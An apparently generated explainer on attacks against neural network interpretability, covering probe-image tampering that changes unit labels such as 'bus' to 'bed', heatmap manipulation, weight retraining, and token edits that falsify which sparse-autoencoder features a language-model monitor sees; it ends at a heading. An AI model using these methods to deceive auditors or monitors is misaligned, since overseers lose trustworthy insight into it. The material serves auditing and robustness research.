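# Adversarial manipulation of neural network interpretability measurements, and whether pruning reduces it

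## What are interpretability measurements, and what does pruning do to a network?

An interpretability measurement is a procedure that produces a human-readable description of what a part of a trained neural network responds to, or of which part of an input mattered to the network's output. The description may be a word, a sentence, a heatmap or a score. Engineers and auditors want such descriptions because people can learn almost nothing by reading the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Pruning removes some of those weights, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. A developer may well have pruned a network before submitting it for inspection.

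*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes an auditor who checks an image classifier for bias by looking for parts of it that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor cannot collect suitable images for every task and so relies on the developer, who has a motive to tamper with them. The paper gives an example using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Unit 191 of a late layer is labelled "bus", but after changes to the images that are too small for a person to notice, it is labelled "bed", even though the network itself has not changed. If the developer had pruned the network beforehand, would the label have been harder to change, easier, or about the same?

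### How a unit gets its label

Most of the research on this question uses convolutional networks, which process images with small grids of weights called filters. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 2×2 filter slides across a 3×3 greyscale image. At each of the filter's four possible positions, the network multiplies the four weights by the four pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The four sums form a 2×2 grid called an activation map, and each number in it is an activation. The network then applies another function to the map, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, which become the input of the next layer. A unit, or channel, is a filter together with the map it produces. Much of the literature calls it a neuron.

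The best-known way of labelling units comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It needs a probe set, which is a collection of images shown to the network to find out what its units respond to. The paper's probe set, Broden, has annotations for individual pixels, so in a picture of a street one can look up which pixels belong to a bus, which belong to a wheel and which are grey. The method tests every unit against 1,197 such concepts in three steps.

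1. Run the whole probe set through the network and collect the unit's activations at every position in every image. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
2. For each image, enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form a binary mask, M(x).
3. Compare the mask with the annotated region L(x) of each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU: the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images x:

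IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The invented 4×4 image below illustrates the arithmetic. B marks a pixel that annotators labeled as part of a bus, and U marks a pixel where the unit reaches its threshold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | – | – | – |
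| Row 2 | B | B | B and U | U |
| Row 3 | B | B | B and U | U |
| Row 4 | – | – | – | – |

The two regions share two pixels and together cover eight, so the IoU for this image is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose a second image contains a four-pixel bus to which the unit does not respond. This image adds nothing to the intersection and four pixels to the union, so the score for "bus" over both images falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the same unit scores 0.15 for "bed", its label is still "bus", but by a narrow margin. An attacker can change the label by making another concept score highest, even if the unit still responds to buses.

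A cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks because the masks are small. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the mask fills 0.5%, a mask that lies wholly inside the concept scores only 0.1. Other papers use slightly different cutoffs, such as 0.05 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), and the choice changes how many units count as interpretable. Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same when they varied the cutoff.

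The labels are imperfect even without manipulation. Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether each label described the image patches that most strongly activated the unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. In a second experiment, the researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a weighted combination of the old ones, and let the rest of the network undo the rotation. The network's predictions stayed exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts its units detected fell by 80%. This matters for manipulation because it shows that labels can change without any change in predictions, so an accuracy test cannot verify them.

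Newer methods follow the same general procedure but replace IoU with another measure of similarity between a unit and a concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats all these methods as a search for the concept most similar to a unit, and proves bounds on the error from using a finite probe set. For common measures, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of probe examples. IoU uses only the examples where the unit is active or the concept is present, so its scores for rare concepts are noisier. The proof assumes that the probe images are drawn independently and at random from the population of interest. A doctored probe set breaks that assumption, and making the set larger does not by itself protect against the doctoring.

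### Heatmaps and sentences

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, describes a single prediction, unlike a unit's label. It is a heatmap of how much each input pixel mattered to that prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version for a given image and class. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the network's score for a class such as "bus" changes as a pixel's value changes. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient there is 5, and the map shows a bright spot. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, starts from the activation maps of a late layer. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result is a coarser picture of the regions that counted in favour of the class.

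Network Dissection can only assign concepts from its list. MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, instead generates a free-text description of a unit, such as "colorful dots and lines". It collects the image regions that activate the unit most strongly and searches for a description that is much more probable for those regions than for units in general. According to *CoSy* (2024), one trained model estimates p(s | regions), the probability that a person would describe the regions with the sentence s, and another estimates p(s), the probability that a person would use s for any unit. The score is essentially log p(s | regions) − log p(s), with an adjustable weight on the second term. With invented numbers, "an object" might have a probability of 0.3 in both cases and score zero, while "bus windows", at 0.1 for these regions and 0.001 in general,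 would score about 4.6. Unit descriptions have since spread to language models. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces this to a 2023 proposal for labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

### What pruning removes

Weight pruning, also called unstructured pruning, sets individual weights to zero. The usual method ranks all weights by absolute value and removes the smallest. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) writes the rule as a mask that keeps weight j if |Wⱼ| ≥ γ, where the threshold γ is chosen so that a share 1 − ρ of the weights remains at sparsity ρ. For example, pruning the eight weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −0.7, 0.02, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.6 to 50% sparsity keeps 0.9, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.6. Although the rule is crude, *Optimization over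 Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) rates it as very competitive at moderate rates of pruning. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) reported that pruning followed by retraining reduced the number of connections by a factor of 9 to 13 without loss of accuracy, which corresponds to a sparsity of roughly 89% to 92%.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states the assumption behind the magnitude criterion, which is that small weights have a negligible effect on the network's prediction. This assumption concerns only predictions, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that pruning will preserve a unit's label or a heatmap.

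Filter pruning, a kind of structured pruning, removes whole filters. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) rank the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and delete the lowest-ranked. Deleting a filter also removes its activation map and the weights in the next layer that apply to that map. If half the filters are removed from each of two neighbouring layers, the later layer keeps only a quarter of its weights, so percentages of filters and of weights are not interchangeable. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images), filter pruning removed 64% of the parameters but only 34% of the computation, and the error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%.

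Frankle and Bau point out that weight pruning leaves the number of units unchanged, so a layer of 500 units at 90% weight sparsity still has 500 units to label. Removing 90% of the layer's filters would leave 50. Li and colleagues note that weight pruning does delete an entire unit if all of its filter's weights fall below the threshold.

Accuracy drops right after pruning, so engineers normally train the network further to recover it, which is called fine-tuning or retraining. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) describe the standard loop as prune, retrain and repeat, and cite work that used it to remove 89% of the weights or 84% of the filters of one CIFAR-10 network. The amount of retraining varies widely. Li and colleagues retrained for a quarter of the original training time at a constant learning rate, while Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the full training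 schedule after every round. Frankle and Bau removed 20% of the remaining weights per round, which leaves 16.8% (0.8⁸) after eight rounds. Each time, they reset the surviving weights to values from early in training, so the network learned much of its task again. All of these are called "pruned networks", although some have had far more opportunity than others to learn something new. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) notes that fine-tuning changes a network even if nobody prunes it. A difference between a pruned network and its original may therefore come as much from the extra training as from the missing weights.

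Pruning is one of several ways to compress a network. Others include quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

### What an attacker can alter

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) classifies attacks on explanations by what the attacker changes. Three targets matter most for the measurements above.

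In the bus and bed example, the attacker targets the probe set, altering the images used to compute the labels but leaving the network unchanged. Anyone who supplies or transmits those images could do this.

An attacker may instead alter the single input that a heatmap is meant to explain. In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, the attacker changes x to x′ so that the prediction stays about the same, f(x) ≈ f(x′), but the explanation changes, g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′). In their example, the network classifies a photograph as a dog both before and after an invisible change, but the heatmap is drastically different afterward.

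Finally, someone who trains or distributes the network can alter its weights to make it give different explanations while keeping nearly the same predictions on all the data. An attacker can also change the input, as in a backdoor attack, where the altered weights produce a false heatmap only when the image contains a particular pattern, such as a sticker.

The defences in Baniecki and Biecek's survey mostly change how the network trains, average several explanation methods, or restrict the data an explanation depends on. They do not include pruning, which engineers developed to save memory and computation. Any protection pruning gives to explanations would be a side effect.

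### Two meanings of a robust explanation

Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021) found in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation robust. One category in their survey, robustness to changes in the model, includes both deliberate manipulation by an adversary and ordinary updates such as retraining on new data. This ambiguity can mislead in discussions of pruning, where "robust" could mean either resistant to attack or stable under pruning. Let ℓ(f, X) be the label that a unit receives in network f with probe set X, p the pruned version of f, and X′ a probe set that an attacker has altered. Resistance to attack means that the altered probe set does not change the label in the pruned network, so ℓ(p, X′) = ℓ(p, X). Stability under pruning means that pruning does not change the label when there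 is no attacker, so ℓ(p, X) = ℓ(f, X).

Stability and resistance can each occur without the other. Pruning might change a label from "bus" to "car", after which no attack succeeds in changing it again. It might also keep the label "bus" but still let an attacker change it to "bed". *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that heatmaps shift after pruning even though the predictions remain correct, which is a finding about stability. The auditor is concerned with resistance, and must also compare whether the same attacker, with the same means, changes fewer labels in p than in f.

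How stable an explanation is depends on how the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for a model to change its decision, such as a loan applicant having a higher income. On a breast cancer data set, 94% of the explanations from one method remained valid after small, bounded changes to the model's parameters, but only 16% did after a change of architecture and 11% after training from a new random starting point. The bounded changes also altered the fewest predictions. Heavy pruning followed by long retraining is probably closer to changing the architecture or training from a new starting point, so a guarantee that covers small parameter changes is little evidence that explanations would remain valid after it.

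## How can altered probe images change the concept assigned to a neuron?

A unit's label depends on the probe images as well as on the network, so someone who controls the images can change the label without changing the network's weights. In 2023, Srivastava and colleagues were the first to show this for methods that label individual units. Their attack on Network Dissection and MILAN remains the clearest test of how easily an interpretability label can change. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) had already described a related attack on methods that use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect a concept in a network's activations. Subtle changes to the example images of the concept were enough to change the interpretation.

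### How Network Dissection and MILAN depend on the probe images

Both methods first mark the pixels of the probe images where the unit's activation reaches its threshold. This step involves only the network and the probe set. Network Dissection then scores candidate labels against the marked pixels using the IoU, while MILAN scores them using its two trained models.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes MILAN, which keeps only the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly and marks the pixels above the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. A captioning model scores how well a phrase fits the marked regions, and a small language model estimates how common the phrase is for units in general. The researchers trained both models on about 60,000 descriptions, which they collected by showing each of 20,000 units' top images to three people. To label a new unit,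 MILAN generates 50 phrases that the captioning model rates as probable and ranks them by fit, with a penalty for common phrases. The penalty has a weight of only 0.2 because the full penalty discourages words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

A MILAN description therefore depends on only 15 images out of tens of thousands. If an attacker can push other images into the top 15, the captioning model will accurately describe those images instead of the ones that should have been there.

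### Turning the attacker's goal into something a computer can minimise

Srivastava and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let xⱼ be the probe images, δⱼ the change to image j, and c*(·) the label that the unit receives from a given set of images. The attacker wants to

minimise maxⱼ ‖δⱼ‖∞ subject to c*({xⱼ + δⱼ}) ≠ c*({xⱼ}),

with all pixel values staying in the valid range. The expression ‖δⱼ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel of image j. In words, the attacker looks for the smallest limit on pixel changes at which some altered version of the probe set gives the unit a different label.

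This problem is hard to solve directly. Standard attacks measure how the quantity of interest responds to a tiny change in each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly. This does not work for a label, which stays "bus" through many small changes and then jumps to "bed". Until the jump, the attacker learns nothing about which direction to go in. The activation threshold causes the same difficulty, since a pixel is either marked or not. The problem is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one.

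Srivastava and colleagues therefore minimise a smoother quantity. For a concept c, let L_c(x) equal 1 at the pixels of image x that show the concept and 0 elsewhere, and let a(x) be the unit's enlarged activation map. The unit's mean activation on the concept is

A_c(x) = Σₖ a(x)ₖ L_c(x)ₖ ÷ Σₖ L_c(x)ₖ,

where k runs over the pixels. For each image, the attacker then minimises

A_source(x + δ) − A_target(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

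The source is the unit's present label and the target is the label that the attacker wants. Minimising the difference makes the unit respond less to buses and more to beds. The method for doing so is projected gradient descent, which repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the difference with respect to every pixel.
2. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the difference.
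3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has activations of 8 and 10 on two bus pixels and 1 and 3 on two bed pixels. The difference between the bus and bed means is 9 − 2 = 7. If the attack changes the activations to 4 and 6 on the bus and 5 and 9 on the bed, the difference falls to 5 − 7 = −2. With a threshold of 7, the mask covers both bus pixels before the attack and only one bed pixel after it.

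Few pictures contain both a bus and a bed, so the attack mostly weakens the neuron's response in some images and strengthens it in others. The two effects reinforce each other because the threshold always admits the same share of activations, so every bed pixel that enters the mask displaces another pixel.

If the attack changes a label at ε = 3/255, an image change of that size is sufficient. But because the attack relies on a surrogate, a better attack might succeed where this one fails. A low success rate on a pruned network could therefore mean either that the network resists manipulation or that this particular search works badly on it.

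### Unit 191, from "bus" to "bed"

Unit 191 is in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network trained on places. With the original probe set, its best label is "bus", with an IoU of 0.15. The attackers altered 2,532 of the 63,296 images, or 4%. At ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels, the score for "bus" fell to 0.10, but the label stayed the same. At 3/255, the label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. This false label fits the unit's activations slightly better than "bus" did before the attack, so an auditor would see nothing suspicious in the score.

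Some targets are harder to reach. Changing the same unit from "bus" to "food" took ε = 5/255 and gave an IoU of 0.11. Unit 482 went from "pot" (0.07) to "stove" (0.10) at ε = 3/255.

The attack also works on MILAN, whose description of unit 191 changed from buses to beds at ε = 3/255 after the researchers altered 800 of 36,500 images. MILAN takes its probe images from the network's validation set, which developers use to measure accuracy. Even the largest perturbation in this experiment lowered accuracy by less than 2%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy might miss the tampering.

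Altering more images did not always bring the description closer to the target. In a further test on unit 191, similarity to the target description rose at first, then fell to a very low value once the researchers altered more than 400 images. They suggest that too many alterations start to affect the unit's response to unrelated concepts. This seems to conflict with their success at 800 images, so attacks on MILAN may need tuning for each unit.

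### Success by layer and by type of concept

Srivastava and colleagues then ran the attack on samples of units from VGG-16 and from ResNet-50, a deeper classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The untargeted version succeeds if a unit's label changes at all, while the targeted version succeeds only if the unit receives the label the attacker chose. Each attack altered less than 10% of the probe images. The table shows the share of tested units whose Network Dissection label changed, with each network's layers listed from input to output.

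| Layer | Untargeted, ε = 2/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 6/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv1_2 | 48% | 52% | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| VGG-16 conv3_3 | 35% | 58% | 67% | 14% | 26% |
| VGG-16 conv4_3 | 57% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 47% |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 71% | 96% | 96% | 49% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 layer1 | 16% | 76% | 88% | 21% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 layer2 | 29% | 85% | 92% | 20% | 43% |
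| ResNet-50 layer3 | 75% | 99% | 99% | 28% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 layer4 | 79% | 99% | 99% | 23% | 32% |

At 4/255, the untargeted attack changed 96% to 99% of labels in the deepest layers. The best result for the targeted attack, which tries to assign a chosen label, was 57%, in conv5_3 at 6/255. Hiding a suspicious label is therefore much easier than replacing it with a particular innocent one.

The untargeted attack still uses a target concept, chosen at random. When the attack had no target and only lowered the unit's response to its current concept, success in conv5_3 at 4/255 fell from 96% to 54%, and in conv1_2 from 52% to zero. A unit can keep the label "bus" after its response to that concept weakens, as long as no other concept overtakes it. Strengthening the unit's response to another concept makes this much less likely.

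Deeper layers are generally easier to attack, with exceptions. In VGG-16, conv2_2 was harder to attack than the layer before it, with a success rate of 22% at 4/255, and in ResNet-50, targeted success peaked in layer3. The trend is probably partly due to deeper units responding to more pixels. A unit in conv1_2 responds to a patch of 5×5 pixels, or 75 colour values, whereas a unit in conv5_3 responds to a region 196 pixels wide, with more than 100,000 values. Thousands of tiny changes to these values can add up to a large change in the unit's response, particularly since the dozen layers they pass through may amplify them.

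The attack's success also varied with the type of concept. In VGG-16, the untargeted attack changed every tested label that named an object, a part of an object, a scene or a material, but it changed colour and texture labels less often. This makes sense for colours, because a shift of four levels out of 256 cannot turn a grey wall red, and a unit that measures redness fairly directly will barely respond to it. Pixel values have no such simple relation to a concept like "bus". But units for colours are common in early layers and units for objects in late ones, so these results cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of the concept. If pruning shifted a network's labels from objects towards colours, the attack would probably succeed less often, even if no individual label had become harder to change.

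The 52% in conv1_2 doesn't seem to fit this explanation. Many early units may have several concepts with nearly equal scores, so that a small change to the probe images changes which concept scores highest. The targeted attack's 5% success rate fits this, since a small change can raise a concept that was already close to the top but seldom one chosen in advance.

These percentages come from few units. The 96.08% in conv5_3 is 49 out of 51 units, in a layer of 512. If the 51 were a random sample, the 57% for targeted attacks would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 70%. A similar test on a pruned network would have to give a very different percentage before anyone could attribute the difference to pruning.

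### What counts as a changed label, and how much random noise changes

For Network Dissection, Srivastava and colleagues count a unit as manipulated if its top concept changes at all. A switch between two closely related words therefore counts as much as a switch from "bus" to "bed".

MILAN's descriptions need a different criterion because two phrases can differ in wording but mean the same thing. The researchers used the F1-BERT score, which uses a language model to compare two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1.0. They count a description as manipulated if its score against the original is 0.642 or lower. They chose this cutoff by reading 500 pairs of descriptions, judging whether each pair meant the same thing, and finding the value at which pairs with the same meaning were classed as different as often as the reverse.

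The cutoff misjudges some pairs. "Doors" changing to "wall" scores 0.858 and counts as unchanged, while "blue areas in pictures" changing to "blue skies" scores 0.552 and counts as manipulated. These errors cancel out in the sample of 500 pairs, but in a test where fewer descriptions truly change, false alarms will outnumber missed changes and the reported rate will be too high. The cutoff is also strict relative to MILAN's own performance. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, MILAN's descriptions of units in networks absent from its training data scored only 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions of the same units. If both papers scale the score the same way, a typical MILAN description and a human description of the same unit would count as different labels.

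The designed attack nevertheless moves MILAN's scores well past the cutoff. In conv5_3, the mean score between original and altered descriptions was 0.46 at ε = 4/255, and in conv1_2 it was 0.89. One description changed from "a table" to "body parts", and one in ResNet-50 changed from "birds" to "human faces". Targeted attacks on MILAN succeeded for at most 40% of units in VGG-16.

In a separate experiment, with no attacker choosing the changes, the researchers added random Gaussian noise to all the probe images. The paper's abstract reports that this changes the concepts of up to 28% of neurons. That is the figure for MILAN in layer conv5_3, compared with 6% for Network Dissection, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures are 42% for MILAN and 18% for Network Dissection. Some of the gap between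 the methods may be due to the cutoff, and some to MILAN's reliance on 15 images, since a small change in which images rank highest can change its phrase for a neuron.

Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, does more damage. It changed 12.5% of Network Dissection labels in conv5_3 at a noise level of 0.02 and 42% at 0.05. The designed attack is still much more efficient. With a limit of 6/255, or about 0.024 on the same scale, it changed 96% of the tested labels while altering less than a tenth of the images.

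Labels also vary with the sample of probe images, even when no pixels are altered. Yan and colleagues resampled the probe images with replacement 100 times and relabelled the units each time. On average, a unit's most frequent Network Dissection label appeared in 79% of the runs for ResNet-50, but in only 28% for ConvNeXt-Base, a newer network. An attack on ConvNeXt-Base could therefore appear to have a high success rate when most of the labels would have changed anyway. A fair test would first measure how often labels change without an attack and count only the excess.

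### One unit at a time

The attack minimises an objective defined for a single unit, its current concept and one target. Each attack counted in the success rates uses its own altered copy of the probe set. The 96% success rate for conv5_3 therefore means that an attacker who picks one unit in that layer can almost always change its label. Srivastava and colleagues do not test whether one altered probe set can change the labels of a whole layer, so the 96% cannot be read as the share of labels an auditor would get wrong by using one such set for the entire layer.

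A joint attack would be harder to carry out. The developer could minimise the sum of the objectives for many units, but those objectives would conflict. In a street scene, the objective for one unit might require changing the pixels of a tree in one way and the objective for another might require the reverse, and both changes would have to fit within the same ε. The developer would also have to alter more images. Altering up to a tenth of the probe set is enough for one source and one target, but a layer with dozens of different labels would require changes to many more.

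Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, attacked all the channels of a layer together by retraining the network's weights without changing the images. They explain that a single channel is an easy target in their setting because an attacker can set its weights to zero, which lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.2% in one case. An attacker can't do that to a whole layer, because the network needs some information to pass through it. Their attack still replaced most of the top images in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This shows that an attacker who controls the weights can manipulate a whole layer, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who controls only the images.

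Changing the label of one unit is enough to mislead some audits. An auditor looking for units that respond to skin colour may find only two or three, and a dishonest developer would need to disguise only those. The altered images could also change the labels of other units by accident. How often that happens is unknown, but many odd labels elsewhere in the layer might reveal the tampering.

### Defences and newer labelling methods

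The only defence that Srivastava and colleagues built into a network was adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attacker has already altered. They attacked a ResNet-50 that had been trained this way at ε = 2/255. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks on layer3 from 75% to 41% at 2/255, from 99% to 76% at 4/255, and from 99% to 88% at 6/255. The protection was substantial at the attack strength used in training but weakened as the attacks got stronger. Testing only at 2/255 would have made the defence look far better than it is, and a test of pruning that uses only one value of ε could mislead in the same way.

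Keeping the annotations secret also helps a little. The attacker needs to know which pixels show the source concept, and an outsider may lack that information if Network Dissection runs as a cloud service. The attacker can instead use the mask that the unit produced on the clean images, but this reduced untargeted success in conv5_3 at 6/255 from 96% to 46%. (The paper's main text puts the figure at more than 60%, but the detailed results in its appendix do not support that.) Using this mask also limits the attacker to labels that some unit in the network already has.

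An auditor could also compare labels across several versions of the probe set. Yan and colleagues use their repeated sampling to give each unit a short list of likely concepts instead of a single label. On ResNet-50, a list of about two concepts covered 90% of the Network Dissection runs. This helps expose labels that were unstable from the start, but it is a poor defence against tampering because each new sample comes from the same altered images. The unit would keep getting the label "bed", and the auditor would become more confident in it.

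Using independent images is more promising, although the results would be hard to interpret. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared Network Dissection labels from two ordinary image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, with no attacker involved. Of 123 units that responded strongly to both collections, 69 received labels for very different concepts. Only 7 of those 69 passed the 0.04 cutoff for both concepts, so units that detect both concepts explain little of the disagreement. If a developer's probe set and an independent one gave different labels, an auditor therefore could not conclude that the developer had cheated.

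*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) makes independent images easier to obtain because it works with any collection of unlabelled images instead of requiring annotated pixels. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to rate each probe image against each of 20,000 common English words. It also averages the unit's activation map for each image to get a single number. The method then assigns the unit the word whose ratings best fit these numbers, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 takes about four minutes.

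Nobody seems to have published a probe-image attack on CLIP-Dissect or an independent replication of the 2023 results. Altered images could still change the unit's activations, as they do in Network Dissection, or change CLIP's ratings, since CLIP is also a neural network that processes the same images. CLIP-Dissect averages over the activation map, so an attacker doesn't need to move activity to particular pixels, which may make the attack easier. Even without an attack, CLIP-Dissect's labels are less stable on ResNet-50 than Network Dissection's. Yan and colleagues found that the most frequent CLIP-Dissect label appeared in 67% of resampled runs.

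Several later methods change the part of the procedure that the attack exploits. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites the attack and expresses hope that explanations covering a unit's whole range of activations will be less susceptible than those based on the highest ones. This is plausible, since an attacker would have to change the unit's behaviour on many more images, but it is untested. Most methods still generate candidate labels from strongly activating images alone, according to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026). Its own method adds images that look similar but activate the unit only weakly, to isolate what the unit responds to. An attacker would have to account for this second set of images, but could also tamper with it.

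Replacing human annotators with software gives attackers another way to manipulate explanations. Some methods identify concept regions with a segmentation model, a network that outlines the objects in an image. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) warns that someone could subtly alter these outlines to distort the explanations, and leaves the problem to future research. Such an attack would leave the probe images and the network being explained unchanged.

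The closest work on language models concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a language model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, which researchers label. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt and checked which features became active. In their main experiment, on the Gemma2-9B model, they could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off in most settings, and about 90% when switching features off. The attack failed only when they tried to activate the features that responded least to the prompt, many of which probably never activate for any text.

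The language model's activations still seemed to represent the meaning of the altered prompts much as before. Simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from those activations, such as whether a prompt was harmful, missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than on the original prompts. As a control, the researchers replaced one word with a synonym. This changed about 30% of the set of most active features but never switched on or off the individual features they had selected. Unlike the attack on unit 191, this attack leaves each feature's label unchanged and gives the monitor a false report of which labelled features a prompt has activated.

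## How can altered inputs or altered weights change an explanation?

An attacker who cannot change the probe set can still alter the network's weights or the image used to produce a heatmap. Much as with unit 191, the attacker tries to change the explanation as far as possible without changing the predictions. Altered weights can mislead the auditor about every image, while an altered image does so for only one prediction.

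### Moving a heatmap by altering the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the attack on single images. For an image x with heatmap I(x), the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class,

where D measures how much the heatmap has changed. The scores in each heatmap add up to 1, so a map that merely becomes fainter overall does not count as different. The researchers tried three versions of D. The top-k attack lowers the total score on the k pixels that mattered most at the start. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses.

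The search is a form of projected gradient descent, as in the attack on unit 191, but each round moves every pixel by half a level, on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that raises D. The search does not steer the image back towards its original class if the class changes. After 300 rounds, the attacker picks the image with the largest D among those that still receive the original class.

Most image networks replace negative numbers with zero, which makes it harder to search for an altered image that changes the heatmap. This step makes the class score a function built from linear pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece, so a tiny change to a pixel leaves the heatmap exactly as it was and gives the search no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth approximation during the search, and the resulting images also changed the original network's heatmaps.

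They measured success in three ways, which the invented heatmap below illustrates for a strip of five pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score after | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain among the k highest. With k = 2, it is zero here because pixels 4 and 5 have replaced pixels 1 and 2. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Here it is −0.7. The centre shift is the distance between the two centres of mass. Here the centre moves from position 2.1 to 3.75, a shift of 1.65 pixels.

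The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced overlap and rank correlation far more than random changes of the same size did. In one targeted attack at ε = 8, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the heatmap highlighted a cloud above the truck.

However, even when the researchers moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three heatmap methods they tested. The general shape of the maps hardly changed, because the noise mostly reshuffled scores within small areas. Of the three measures, the centre shift agreed best with how different two maps looked to a person. Readers of a pruning study that reported only top-k overlap, without the figure for random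 noise, could therefore mistake this reshuffling for successful manipulation.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. It adds up the gradients at many points (100 in this study) between a reference image and the real one, so the attacker has to change the network's behaviour along the whole path. The small images of CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of input dimensions and partly to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes.

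The same idea works on influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training images that contributed most to it. The researchers took a network that tells roses from sunflowers and altered 200 test images in a single step to reduce the influence of the top three training images. At ε = 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one example, the network classified a sunflower correctly with even higher confidence after the change, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

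Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the heatmap method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The fragility is in the network, so changing the network, for example by pruning it, could in principle reduce that fragility. They also compared the direction in which a small change to the image most alters the heatmap with the direction in which it most alters the prediction. The two directions are the same in a one-layer network but can differ in deeper ones. Evidence that pruning protects a network's predictions from attack is therefore not evidence that it protects the heatmaps.

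### Retraining the network to produce misleading heatmaps

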